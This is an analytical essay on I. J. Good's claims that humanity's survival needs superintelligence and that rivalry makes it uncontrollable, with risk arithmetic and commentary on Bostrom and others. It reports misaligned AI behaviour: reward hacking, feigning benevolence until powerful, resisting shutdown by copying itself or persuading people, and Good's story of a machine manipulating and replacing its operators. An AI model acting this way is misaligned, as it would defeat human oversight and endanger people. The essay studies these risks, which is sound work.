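# Whether human survival requires superintelligence, and whether competition makes it uncontrollable

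## The two claims and what would have to be true for each

The statistician I. J. Good began *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." In 1998 he suspected that "survival" should be "extinction", because competition between nations would leave people unable to stop the machines from taking over. He wrote this in a biographical note that the filmmaker James Barrat later made public in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. These remarks contain two claims. The survival claim is that humanity will probably not survive unless it builds an ultraintelligent machine early. The competition claim is that rivalry between states or companies makes the machine impossible to control.

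Good offered the second remark as a correction of the first, but the two claims are compatible. Humanity might need superintelligence and be unable to build it safely. Both claims could also be false, so evidence against one is not evidence for the other.

### The terms

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Most writers now call this superintelligence. It is a stage beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), which *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. The paper suggests that superintelligence might be as far above humans as humans are above frogs or field mice.

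Good argued that a machine better than every human at every intellectual activity would lead to an "intelligence explosion". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine would design better machines than any human can. Its successors would design better ones still, leaving human intelligence far behind. The first step follows from the definition of such a machine, but the speed and extent of later improvement depend on whether returns shrink once the easy improvements run out and whether chips or electricity run short. Rendall and colleagues describe a modern version in which AI improves algorithms, the quality of AI chips and the number of chips that factories can make, all of which lead to better AI. The explosion matters to the competition claim because it could turn a lead of a few months into a decisive advantage, meaning a lead in power large enough to dominate all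 rivals.

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The definition includes a world in which people survive but machines rule and people can never regain a say.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, defines alignment as the challenge of making AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests. Rendall and colleagues give two reasons why this is hard. Developers train systems with rewards that stand in for what people want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn the reward. Training also shapes what a system does without determining why it does it, so many different goals could produce the same good behaviour in tests, and some of them would produce different behaviour later. A misaligned system need not be hostile or even conscious. Rendall and colleagues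 borrow Stephen Hawking's comparison to an engineer who has nothing against ants but floods an anthill to build a hydroelectric plant.

### What the survival claim requires

The survival claim requires three things to be true: dangers exist that would otherwise destroy humanity, only superintelligence can avert them, and it must come early.

Barrat thinks the dangers Good had in mind were the nuclear arms race, pollution and war. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, points instead to future technologies, especially synthetic biology and molecular nanotechnology. The claim that such dangers would destroy humanity is easier to accept over longer periods. Suppose the hazard rate, the probability per year of a catastrophe given that none has happened yet, is constant at one in a thousand. Humanity then has a 90 percent chance of lasting a century and a 37 percent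 chance of lasting a millennium. At one in a hundred, the chance of lasting a century is 37 percent. Any constant rate above zero eventually leads to catastrophe, so the dispute is about how large the hazard is in the coming decades and whether it is rising or falling. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, thinks it will probably rise as powerful technologies other than AI appear.

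Bostrom also writes that one could maintain "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". That resembles Good's sentence, but much of its force comes from the fact that disease and ageing kill about 170,000 people a day and will eventually kill everyone now alive. This may be a reason to build superintelligence quickly, but it doesn't show that the species needs superintelligence to survive, because humanity has always outlived its members.

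The word "only" makes the middle premise hard to establish. Bostrom expects that an aligned superintelligence could advise on the consequences of world-scale decisions, help states avoid war and counter new bioweapons. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) consider a related objection to their own work, that if superintelligence turns out aligned, people can use it to solve their other problems, so everything except alignment can wait. Both views concern what superintelligence could do. The survival claim also requires that nothing else would be enough, including treaties, vaccines, better institutions and more limited AI. A critic can accept every benefit Bostrom lists and still reject the premise by naming a remedy for each danger that doesn't require superintelligence.

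Whether humanity needs superintelligence early depends on how two kinds of risk compare. A state risk grows with the time spent in a dangerous condition, as the risk of nuclear war grows with each year that the arsenals exist. A transition risk comes once, during the change from one condition to another, and preparation may reduce it. Building superintelligence is mostly a transition risk. As McAleese explains, delay gives researchers more time to work on alignment but also exposes humanity to other risks for longer, so the case for delay is stronger when the risk from AI is larger relative to all the other risks combined.

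Suppose, using invented numbers, that building superintelligence today carries a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, that success would end all other dangers, and that a year of waiting carries a 0.2 percent chance of some other catastrophe. If a year of research lowers the 20 percent to 19, waiting raises the odds of survival from 80 percent to nearly 81. If it lowers the 20 percent only to 19.9, waiting makes the odds very slightly worse. The survival claim therefore depends partly on the pace of safety research, which Good's sentence leaves out.

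Building the machine could be a disaster even if all three premises are true. Good knew this in 1965 and added the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". His later worry about international competition concerns that condition, not the three premises.

### Two things that "control" can mean

People control the development of superintelligence if they can decide whether it is built, when and by whom. An example would be the global ban that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As Bostrom describes the ban, nations would enforce a prohibition on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms.

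Control over the machine is the power to direct, correct or stop a superintelligence once it exists. For example, an engineer might see a running system do harm and switch it off. Rendall and colleagues doubt that this would work on a superintelligence. Being switched off would defeat almost any aim the system had, so it would have reason to resist, and it could spread copies of itself over the internet or talk people into leaving it on. They conclude that the only chance to stop a superintelligence that would resist is before it becomes superintelligent. On that view, control over the machine is weak in exactly the cases where people would want it, so they would have to rely mostly on control over development.

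Control over a superintelligent machine and control over its development can each exist without the other. A company might secretly build a superintelligence that obeys it in everything, leaving the rest of humanity with no control over development. An international project might have full authority over when to build one, then lose control of the machine on its first day.

Losing control of the machine is also different from failing to align it. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), an article on states' legal duty to regulate AI, ranks partial solutions to the problem and places a controllable but misaligned machine below an aligned machine that nobody can control. If that ranking is correct, Good's 1998 inference from "taking over" to "extinction" needs the further assumption that the machines that take over will have the wrong aims.

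### What the competition claim requires

Rivalry could cost people control by three routes.

Rivals may be unable to abstain from building superintelligence. A government or company can believe that it is far too dangerous and build it anyway, because otherwise somebody else would build it first. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes those who race while fearing catastrophe as stuck in a collective action problem. They lose control over development. This requires a rival who really is racing, and Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is, since they see little of the secrecy and technology control that marked the nuclear arms race. Much also depends on whether the parties are in a prisoner's dilemma, where racing is the better choice whatever the other side does, or in a trust dilemma, where each would hold back if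 it were sure the other would too.

Competitors may also skimp on safety. Rendall and colleagues write that developing AGI is faster and easier without regard for safety, and that a race shortens the time for alignment research, draws people and money away from it and encourages secrecy. Builders will disagree about what is safe, and the least cautious may decide for everybody. The result is loss of control over the AGI. This argument holds only if safety takes extra time and nobody has a large enough lead to absorb the delay. The essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the United States should therefore race harder, build up a lead and use part of it for alignment work. Rendall and colleagues reply that China might attack before the lead was secure, and that a government that had won the race might not choose to use its lead that way.

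Finally, rivals may hand decisions to machines to keep up, because a commander who waits for human judgment loses to one who does not. Rendall and colleagues fear that a race would automate more of warfare, possibly up to the launch of nuclear weapons, and leave less time for decisions in a crisis. They cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent and think states that are losing ground would be most tempted to delegate. Humans could lose control this way without any misalignment or design error, since each system could do just what its owner asked while the owners, one sensible decision at a time, lost the ability to do without it. For this to happen, keeping a human in charge must slow decisions enough to matter, and rivals must be unable to agree to accept the delay together.

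The survival claim therefore needs all three of its premises to be true, while either skimping or delegation is enough to lose control of the machine. Someone who gives each survival premise an 80 percent chance, and treats the three as independent, should give the whole claim about 51 percent. Someone who gives skimping and delegation only a 30 percent chance each of causing a loss of control gets the same total, again assuming independence. That assumption makes the second figure too high, since rivals who skimp probably also delegate. Still, a person can doubt each route to losing control and yet rate the loss as likely as not.

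Good also worded his claim very strongly, writing that "we cannot prevent the machines from taking over". If a race raised the chance of losing control from 5 percent to 20 percent, competition would do great harm, but control would still be possible. Much of the evidence on racing supports this weaker claim, that competition makes losing control more likely.

### The four positions

Taking both claims as simply true or false gives four positions, and each points to a different policy.

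| Survival claim | Competition claim | Policy it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| True | True | Change the rivalry first, through a joint project or a binding agreement among the builders, then build without long delay |
| True | False | Build early, and take care over the last step |
| False | True | Do not build while the rivalry lasts; enforce a ban or a long moratorium |
| False | False | Neither hurry nor ban; apply ordinary safety rules and build if the benefits justify it |

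Bostrom's advice fits the second row, although his reasons mostly concern people now alive. For many settings of his models, he recommends moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). In the top row, haste and delay are both dangerous. One answer is Aschenbrenner's plan to win first and make things safe afterwards, which depends on the size of the lead. Another is a joint project, which depends on whether rivals can trust or verify each other.

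Some well-known positions don't fit the table well. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to extract chains of reasoning from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk from AI. One guest, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, compared permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. If he is right, even a careful builder with no rivals would fail, so rejecting the competition claim does not make control easy. Another guest, the AI researcher Yann LeCun, saw the presence of many competitors as part of what keeps people safe, because he expected breakthroughs to spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting decisive advantage.

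LeCun and Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now. They disagree about how fast capability will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. Koçak and colleagues found the same pattern across the debate on existential risk, where most disagreements are about forecasts and about cause and effect. Their sample was podcast guests, who are an unusual group of experts, but if the pattern holds more widely, evidence and models should be able to move people from one row of the table to another.

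There may be little time for that. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence was an estimate by the evaluator METR that the AI company Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI itself. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that other forecasters have moved the same way, though many sceptics have not. The 2027 date assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, that is, that nobody exercises control over development. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

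## What I. J. Good argued, and why he changed his mind

Good was a codebreaker before he wrote about intelligent machines. He spent the war at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, where Alan Turing was the first of his three chiefs. He takes credit for more than half the theory behind the use of Colossus, an electronic computer that helped to break German messages, in his curriculum vitae (Virginia Tech, 2004). Barrat reports that he and Turing already talked there about thinking machines and automatic chess players. Good then taught at Manchester for three years before returning to secret work. He spent eleven years at Government Communications Headquarters, the British signals intelligence agency, three at a naval laboratory, and two as a consultant to the Institute for Defense Analyses in the United States. He drafted the 1965 paper while he was a consultant there.

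### Utopia, extermination and an oracle for the United Nations

Good's idea of an intelligence explosion predates the 1962 talks that Barrat credits as its origin. Good refers readers to a book review he published in 1951, and by 1959 he had traced the idea's consequences as far as the end of the human race.

Good (1959) discussed the intelligence explosion on the last two pages of a report for IBM about the Perceptron, an early artificial neural network. He expected the explosion to begin with a machine that cost perhaps $100 million. People would then hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines, and nobody would need to work. Whether this led to utopia or to "the extermination of the human race" would depend on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. He did not explain how to give a machine an aim,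 or how to tell whether the machine had adopted it.

He also worried about the speed of the change. He thought a mechanical brain would probably be of little use until it was close to some critical size. If so, the world would go very quickly from having no very good machines to having a great many. Good valued the clumsier attempts to imitate intelligence on ordinary computers because they would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. This is a reason to start research early and go through the last stage slowly, but it doesn't support his 1965 call to finish early.

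Good's next essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), was more cheerful. He supposed that the hard part was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense, people could then build the equivalent of a baby, and for a little more, a baby Newton. They would educate this machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Medicine would advance greatly every month. The machines would also need to advise on politics and economics, because their own existence would cause unemployment and, once disease had gone, overpopulation. If the advice was sensible and the machines looked impressive enough, humanity would at last have "an effective deus ex machina", the god whom ancient dramatists lowered onto the stage to resolve the plot.

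In this essay, Good treats rivalry as a danger of conflict between machines. He thought there should sooner or later be only one such oracle, under United Nations control. Some modern proposals for a single international project resemble this arrangement. If America and Russia built the first two machines, he thought, the machines would not have to fight. They would meet at a summit conference, possibly by satellite, and "presumably decide to connect themselves together into a single machine". He called this a possible route to world government.

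Good's only support for "presumably" is that machines can act as one because they exchange information quickly, while human committees have to talk. But fast communication does not settle whose interests the merged machine would serve. If one machine aims to serve Americans and the other aims to serve Russians, their aims will conflict where the two countries' interests do. The machines might well bargain better than diplomats, but Good assumed they would merge. He also left out the two governments, each of which would have to let its country's most valuable machine join the enemy's.

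In 1962, Good allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought this unlikely. If it did, the main hope of an explosion in the sciences would lie with "specially bred men and women". This matters for the word "only" in the survival claim, because Good had named another way to reach greater intelligence, however unattractive, but wrote three years later as if there were none.

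### The sentence of 1965

The 1965 paper is mostly about design. Most of its more than fifty pages cover neural networks, recall and the physical basis of meaning. Good spends about four pages on what an ultraintelligent machine is, what it would be worth and what it might look like. After the opening sentence on survival, he turns immediately to the need to understand the human brain. His conclusions fill several pages but do not return to survival. In them, he predicts that the machine will more likely than not exist within the twentieth century and that it will transform society "in an unimaginable way".

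Two remarks in between come closest to an argument. The machine "will give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely", he writes, which restates the claim in milder words. He also expects the machines to create social problems, but says they might be able to solve these as well as the problems "created by microbes and men". The dangers presumably include disease and human conflict, then. He does not say which diseases or conflicts could destroy humanity, how likely that is, or why the machine has to come early. The survival claim needs three premises, and he supports only part of one. He gives some reason to think that a superhuman problem-solver would be useful against such dangers, but he does not rule out other remedies.

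Barrat draws on Good's life to fill the gap. The list of dangers, from the arms race to pollution, is Barrat's own interpretation, and he adds the Soviet Union, the Cuban missile crisis, the assassination of President Kennedy and the fighting in Southeast Asia. In his account, Good had already seen machines help defeat a mortal enemy, so it "seemed time for a new Colossus". Golde Holtzman, a fellow statistician and friend, told Barrat that Good felt strongly about the war, the Holocaust and the fate of Turing, whom the British state prosecuted for homosexuality.

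This is plausible, but the dates only partly fit. Good gave the first of the talks behind the paper in October 1962, the month of the missile crisis. He finished the first draft in April 1963, seven months before Kennedy's death, and amended it only slightly afterwards. Good's only explanation is much less detailed than Barrat's. In 1998 he described the sentence as his words "during the Cold War", without naming a danger.

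Good wanted money for the machine, which may also be why his first sentence ties the project to the survival of man. He discusses the machine's value because its cost will be very large, and he hopes that by 1980 the feats of people and computers working closely together will encourage "the donation of large grants". This is a guess about his motive, and it would not make the sentence false, but it would explain why he never went back to defend it.

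The danger also appears in the paper, a page or two after the promise. According to Barrat, people who quote the famous passage on the intelligence explosion often leave out its proviso that the machine be docile. Barrat infers from the proviso that Good did not expect people to work out how to control the machine themselves. If so, the proviso is circular, because a machine's advice on its own control can be trusted only if the machine is already disposed to help, and somebody has to make it so before it can give any advice.

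### The price of the machine

Good also tried to put a price on an ultraintelligent machine. The economist C. F. Carter had estimated that John Maynard Keynes was worth at least £100,000 million to the world, and Good took this sum as his unit. He reasoned that an ultraintelligent machine would by definition be worth far more than one clever man, and that it would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely. He therefore thought that valuing it at a "megakeynes" might not be extravagant. That is a million times Carter's figure, or £10¹⁷, which was about £30 million for every person then alive.

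Simulating all the neurons of a brain, at ten dollars each, might cost a hundred billion dollars. Good doubted that anyone would put up more than a thousandth of a keynes, which is £10⁸ or £100 million. If p is the chance that the money produces a successful machine, the spending pays when

p × £10¹⁷ > £10⁸, that is, when p > 10⁻⁹.

For the smaller sum, the break-even chance is one in a billion. A chance of one in three million would justify even the full hundred billion dollars, about £36 billion at the exchange rate of the time. Good gave his own figure for the chance that would justify the smaller sum, but the online transcription of the paper has lost the exponent and prints "108" with a note to check the superscript. If he wrote 10⁻⁸, he required ten times the break-even chance.

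Hardly any project could fail such a test, and that should make one suspicious of it. Good spoiled the sum himself with a subordinate clause. The machine is worth far more than Keynes, he wrote, "although the sign is uncertain", and a sentence later he mentions the "opposite possibility" that the human race will become redundant. The calculation has no term for that. Suppose that the project also has a probability q of causing a loss as large as the hoped-for gain. The condition is then

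(p − q) × £10¹⁷ > £10⁸, that is, p > q + 10⁻⁹.

If q is one in a hundred, the probability of success must be higher than that, and the extra billionth needed to cover the cost is too small to matter. It would matter only if q were itself close to one in a billion. The question is therefore whether success is more likely than disaster, and estimating what Keynes was worth doesn't help answer it. The same arithmetic also makes a good case for safety research, since spending a hundred million pounds would be worthwhile if it lowered q by more than one in a billion.

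The loss need not equal the gain, however. Good's prize was mainly survival, and how much survival the machine can add or take away depends on how much humanity could have expected anyway. Let s be the chance that humanity survives without the machine. Success, if it makes survival certain, adds 1 − s. Disaster takes away s. Leaving out the cost, and caring about nothing except survival, building is a good bet when

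p / q > s / (1 − s).

If humanity has a 90 percent chance of surviving without the machine, building it is worth the risk only if success is more than nine times as likely as disaster. At 50 percent, success only has to be more likely than disaster. At 10 percent, building the machine is worth the risk even if disaster is eight times as likely as success. Good in effect claims in the paper's opening sentence that s, the chance of surviving without the machine, is small. If s is small enough, almost any risk in building the machine is reasonable. Good's case for building it therefore depends on the value of s, for which he offered no evidence.

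### Switching it off, or asking it about ethics

By 1970 Good was writing more about the dangers. *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970) divided computers into thirteen generations, five of them still to come, and again predicted an ultraintelligent machine within a few decades. Ceruzzi (2022), a historian of computing who found the paper soon after it appeared, recalls it predicting that a computer would at some point spontaneously say "Cogito ergo sum", and shortly afterwards "I am that I am", God's words to Moses. He also remembers the paper as the first public discussion of Colossus.

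lukeprog (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early writing on AI as a catastrophic risk, reproduces what Good had to say about the power switch. Some people had suggested that operators should stand ready to cut off the machine's electricity. Good answered with a story. The machine could recommend who its operators should be. It could recommend that they be well paid, and it could choose older men who would not mind losing their jobs. Then it could replace them with robots. It could have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed.

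The machine needs no force until the last steps. It gives advice and people take it, as Good had looked forward to in 1962, when he expected machines to make useful political suggestions. The power switch fails because the people who control it have come to rely on the machine's judgment about everything else, including who should control the switch. The story assumes that nobody notices the pattern, or that those who notice have no influence. A rule that the machine may never advise on its own staffing would block this plot. Good drew the more general moral that people should keep an eye on the "motivation" of the machines, as they should with politicians. He had given the same advice in 1959, and he still had no method for following it.

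He proposed that an association look for one. He argued that the repercussions of an ultraintelligent machine, "good or bad", would be so enormous that the association should start considering them even if the chance of such a machine arriving soon was small. He hoped it would have thoroughly discussed the implications and safeguards by 1980. The paper also mentions a scheme for "press-button peace", based on computerized international cooperation, so in 1970 he still thought computers might help to end the rivalry of states.

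The same paper imagines that machines take over and people become redundant and "ultimately extinct". The machines' society might continue in a complex and interesting way, but if machines cannot be conscious, nobody would be there to find it interesting, and it would be a "zombie world". Good put the value of such a world at zero. He preferred it to societies in which most people live in misery while a few live in luxury, whose value he thought negative. The passage treats extinction as a later result of the takeover, once people have no function left, whereas Good's later writing did not separate the two.

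In a 1982 passage that lukeprog also quotes, Good complained that the problems of philosophy were nowhere near solved after 2,500 years, and asked whether people had to solve them before they could design an ethical machine. He would not rule out building an ultraintelligent machine first and asking it to solve them. People would have less to fear from a machine that could work out for itself what is right, provided that it also acted on its conclusions. Whether it did so would depend on its aims, because an intelligent machine might describe human ethics perfectly without aiming to follow them. People would also have to run the machine safely while it was still working out the answer. As with the docile machine he described in 1965, Good hoped the finished machine would provide something its builders needed beforehand.

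### The note of 1998

In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave Good its Computer Pioneer Award. According to the society's profile of him, *Irving John (Jack) Good*, the award honoured his wartime cryptology and statistics and his early work on Colossus. At the organisers' request, he wrote a playful biography of himself in the third person, but nobody read it aloud at the ceremony.

Barrat learned of it more than a decade later. After Good died in 2009, Barrat went to Blacksburg, Virginia, where Good had lived since 1967, to talk to his friends. He asked Leslie Pendleton, Good's assistant and travel companion since 1980, whether Good had ever discussed the intelligence explosion. She said Good had changed his mind about it, but she couldn't at first remember the occasion. She remembered it on the last day of Barrat's visit and gave him a copy of the biography with some other papers.

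In the few lines that matter, Good corrects "survival" to "extinction", complains about international competition and adds the verdict "He thinks we are lemmings." He then repeats a remark from the 1965 paper, that man will probably construct the deus ex machina in his own image. In 1965 the remark was about engineering, since he expected the designers to copy the brain. After the sentence about lemmings, it sounds like a warning that they might copy human failings too, although Good doesn't say so.

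After the substitution, the extinction of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. Taken literally, this implies that people could avoid that extinction by never building the machine. Good's remark about competition rules out this escape, since he expected each nation to build the machine because the others might.

That account is a reconstruction, since Good names competition as the cause but doesn't explain how it works. He could have meant that no country can safely abstain, that rivals will neglect safety, or that they will hand over decisions in order to keep up. His comparison to lemmings, which in legend follow one another over a cliff, fits the first reading best. He also gives no reason to think that agreements between states must fail. The note is very weak evidence about the world. It does show that Good had become gloomy about a question he had thought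 about for forty years, and that he blamed governments and peoples more than machines.

Good may not have settled on his later view. In 2005 Virginia Tech reissued the first pages of his 1965 paper as a technical report, and the opening sentence still included the word "survival". This is weak evidence either way, because Good was 88 and a reprint doesn't necessarily reflect his views at the time.

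### From the summit conference to the lemmings

In 1962 Good expected an American and a Russian machine to make peace over a satellite link, but in 1998 he expected competition between nations to lead to machines taking control of everyone. He did not explain the change in any of his writing, so what follows is inference.

The end of the Cold War is the obvious candidate for what changed Good's mind, because he mentions it. If he was thinking of nuclear war when he wrote that survival depended on the machine, the danger had receded by 1998 and humanity had survived without the machine's help. In the bet above, s had gone up, but it is less clear how far it should have gone up. A danger of 5 percent a year would have left humanity an 18 percent chance of surviving from 1965 to 1998, and a danger of 1 percent a year a 72 percent chance. Survival is therefore fair evidence against the higher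 figure but very weak evidence against the lower one. The evidence is weaker still because nobody would be around to consider it if humanity had not survived.

This explains why he might drop "survival", but not why he would replace it with "extinction", and it fits poorly with the reason he gave. The contest between the superpowers was far milder in 1998 than in 1962, when it did not trouble him. If competition worried him more when there was less of it, his view of how people behave under competition must have changed. In 1962 he could imagine the United Nations controlling the only oracle, and in 1970 he was still writing about press-button peace. Some time after that he seems to have lost faith in such cooperation, perhaps partly because his 1980 deadline for a thorough discussion of the safeguards had passed.

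It is also possible that Good's forecast changed less than his opinion of it. In 1962 he described two national machines deciding by themselves to merge, and so bringing about a world government. Those machines would have taken over in the ordinary sense, but Good considered this a happy ending because he assumed that the merged machine would serve people and answer to the United Nations. In 1966 the novelist D. F. Jones gave much the same premise, rival superpowers with a supercomputer each, a nightmarish outcome in *Colossus*. The writer whom lukeprog cites as Cade argued that year that nations would have to surrender control to machines or submit to nations that had done so. After his own story about the operators and the power switch, Good could hardly keep assuming that a machine with so much influence would stay under anybody's control.

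Barrat, who had thought of Good as an optimist, calls the note a "U-turn". The note does reverse the one sentence, but Good had written about extermination since 1959, redundancy since 1965 and extinction since 1970. He had always said that a good outcome depended on the machines' aims or their docility. In 1998 he stopped believing that competing nations would meet that condition before they built the machine.

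Julius Lukasiewicz had combined Good's two claims long before 1998. In *The Ignorance Explosion* (1974), as lukeprog quotes him, he wrote that the survival of man "may depend" on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, or that the machine "may take over and render the human race redundant". Because he used "may" for both outcomes, his statement is easier to defend than anything Good wrote on the point, but it is also less useful, since it doesn't indicate which outcome is likelier. Lukasiewicz doubted that a "merely intelligent man" could predict the effects of such a machine at all. If he was right, Good's 1965 sentence and his 1998 correction are equally groundless. But the survival claim also concerns dangers unrelated to machines, and people can study those without predicting what a superintelligence would do. The roboticist Hans Moravec named several in 1988, including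 deadly viruses and asteroids, when he argued for rushing ahead with intelligent machines despite the threat they posed.

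## Superintelligence as protection against other dangers

The dangers that Moravec listed in *Mind Children* (1988) would threaten humanity even without nuclear weapons. In the passage that lukeprog quotes, Moravec admits that machines only as clever as people would have enormous advantages in competition with them. He asks why anyone should rush to build them, and answers that "we have very little choice, if our culture is to remain viable". Sooner or later, he argues, an unstoppable virus will evolve, a large asteroid will hit the earth, the sun will expand, invaders will come from the stars or a black hole will swallow the galaxy. He reasons that bigger and more competent cultures can cope with bigger shocks, which are rarer, so a culture that grows fast enough has "a finite chance of surviving forever".

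"Finite" here means greater than zero. The chance of surviving forever is exp(−H), where H is the hazard rate added up over the whole future. A constant hazard makes H infinite and the chance zero, and so does a hazard that falls too slowly. If the hazard starts at 0.1 percent a year and halves every century, H is about 0.14 and the chance of surviving forever is 87 percent. If it halves only each time the elapsed time doubles, H grows without limit and humanity eventually dies out. Growth therefore has to cut the hazard quickly, and the passage doesn't show that it would.

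Moravec also wants to save "our culture", which is not quite the same as saving people. His title presents intelligent machines as humanity's children, who could carry on the culture after humans have died out. Someone who cares about human survival can't count that as a success.

His examples also don't explain the rush to build superintelligence. The sun will not become a red giant for about five billion years, so a superintelligence finished in 2500 would help against it as much as one finished in 2030.

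### Superintelligence before nanotechnology

Protection against other dangers is a reason to build superintelligence quickly only if one of those dangers is approaching. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom gave the example of advanced nanotechnology, the ability to build devices and weapons molecule by molecule, which people might use in war or terrorism. He assumed that if superintelligence is feasible, somebody will probably build it sooner or later, so humanity will have to face its risks anyway. If it arrives before nanotechnology, it can protect people from nanotechnology. Otherwise, people will have to survive nanotechnology without its help and then survive superintelligence too. Bostrom concluded that the way to minimise the overall risk was to build superintelligence, "with great care, as soon as possible".

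Let s be the chance that superintelligence is fatal and n the chance that nanotechnology is fatal without a superintelligence to manage it. If superintelligence comes first, the chance of survival is 1 − s. If nanotechnology comes first, it is (1 − n)(1 − s), which is lower. This holds even if superintelligence is by far the more dangerous of the two.

This argument, however, assumes that s is the same in both orders. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) points this out about all such "sooner-is-better" arguments. If the risk falls to s′ when superintelligence comes later, nanotechnology first is the better order whenever (1 − n)(1 − s′) is greater than 1 − s. With s at 30 percent and n at 5 percent, s′ has to be below about 26 percent. A few decades of successful safety research might reduce the risk that far.

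Bostrom also argues that if natural hazards are small, it matters little whether superintelligence comes in twenty years or two hundred, as long as it comes before the other dangerous technologies. Governments could therefore try to slow nanotechnology instead of hurrying superintelligence. Scientists often object that blocking research is futile because somebody else will do it, though Bostrom notes that they rarely raise this objection when a government proposes to increase their funding. He replies that even if every possible technology is eventually developed, policy can still affect when it arrives, who develops it and in what circumstances.

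Bostrom gives several reasons to expect superintelligence to become safer over a few decades. When he wrote, researchers had only recently recognised the problem of controlling it, and most of the best ideas had emerged in about the previous ten years. States might learn to cooperate better. Genetic selection might also produce more capable researchers. They would speed up AI, but he thinks they would help more with control, because it depends more on foresight and theory, and less on trial and error, than building AI does.

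The same chapter also gives reasons against waiting. Better computer hardware makes it easier to build a powerful system by brute force, with less understanding of how it works, and makes a sudden jump in capability more likely. A superintelligence built after fifty more years of hardware progress could therefore be harder to control than one built now. People also may not use the extra time to prepare. Eric Drexler, who popularised molecular nanotechnology, argued that society would prepare for it only once a large research effort was under way, so that effort should start while the technology was still far off. Bostrom describes this argument without endorsing it. Applied to AI, it implies that some of the waiting time would be wasted, because many people would postpone safety work until the machine seemed close.

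On balance Bostrom favoured delay in 2014, at least when he counted future people equally with those now alive. He argued that transition risks, which he calls "step risks", depend more on preparation than on speed, just as crossing a minefield twice as fast does not halve the danger. He thought the "state risk", which builds up the longer the world stays as it is, was low at the time, so ten years' delay would add very little danger and might allow much better preparation. This differs from his 2003 paper, which assumed that waiting would do nothing to make the machine safer.

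### One ability, two effects

Superintelligence could protect humanity from other dangers, but it could also be a danger itself. Yudkowsky (2008) discussed both possibilities in the chapter *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, and Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) developed them briefly in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. An AI smarter than humans could help to eradicate diseases and avert nuclear risks over the long term. It could also harvest all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy. If it found uses for that energy that served its goals better than keeping people alive, humanity would probably not survive.

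Whether a superintelligence protects people or harms them depends on its goals, so the authors proposed working on "Friendly AI", meaning AI with benevolent motives that remain stable while it improves itself. They warned that an AI with other goals might imitate benevolence until it was powerful. If they are right, a builder can't tell whether a machine will protect people by checking whether it has been helpful so far.

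This makes it hard to get the protection without the danger. A machine that can find every hidden laboratory and prevent every war has to be extremely powerful, and the same power would make an error in its goals fatal. A weaker machine would be safer but would prevent less, and a later section discusses whether it could prevent enough. In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky also warns that people tend to conclude too early that they understand AI, and that there is little empirical data for quantifying its risks. Any percentage for the machine's danger, including those below, is a judgment rather than a measurement.

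### What waiting costs

A simple formula makes the trade-off precise. Suppose people can build superintelligence now, with a probability p₀ that it is fatal, or wait T years and build it then, with a probability p_T. The hazard rate from everything else is h. Suppose also that a successful superintelligence ends all other dangers. The chances of survival are then

building now: 1 − p₀

waiting T years: exp(−hT) × (1 − p_T)

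The factor exp(−hT) is the chance of getting through the wait without some other catastrophe. Waiting gives the better chance of survival when

p_T < 1 − (1 − p₀) × exp(hT).

Suppose the machine's risk today, p₀, is 10 percent and the wait, T, is 50 years. If h, the annual chance of some other catastrophe, is 1 in 14,000, the chance of one during the wait is about 0.36 percent. Waiting is then safer if research lowers the machine's risk below about 9.7 percent, a reduction of about a thirtieth. If h is 0.1 percent, the chance of another catastrophe during the wait is 4.9 percent, and research must lower the machine's risk below about 5.4 percent, a reduction of almost half.

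No amount of research can justify waiting T years if other dangers are more likely to kill everyone in that time than the machine is today. With these numbers, a fifty-year wait isn't justified if the hazard from other dangers is above about 0.21 percent a year, or 1 in 475, even if the machine would then be perfectly safe. A shorter wait could still be worthwhile.

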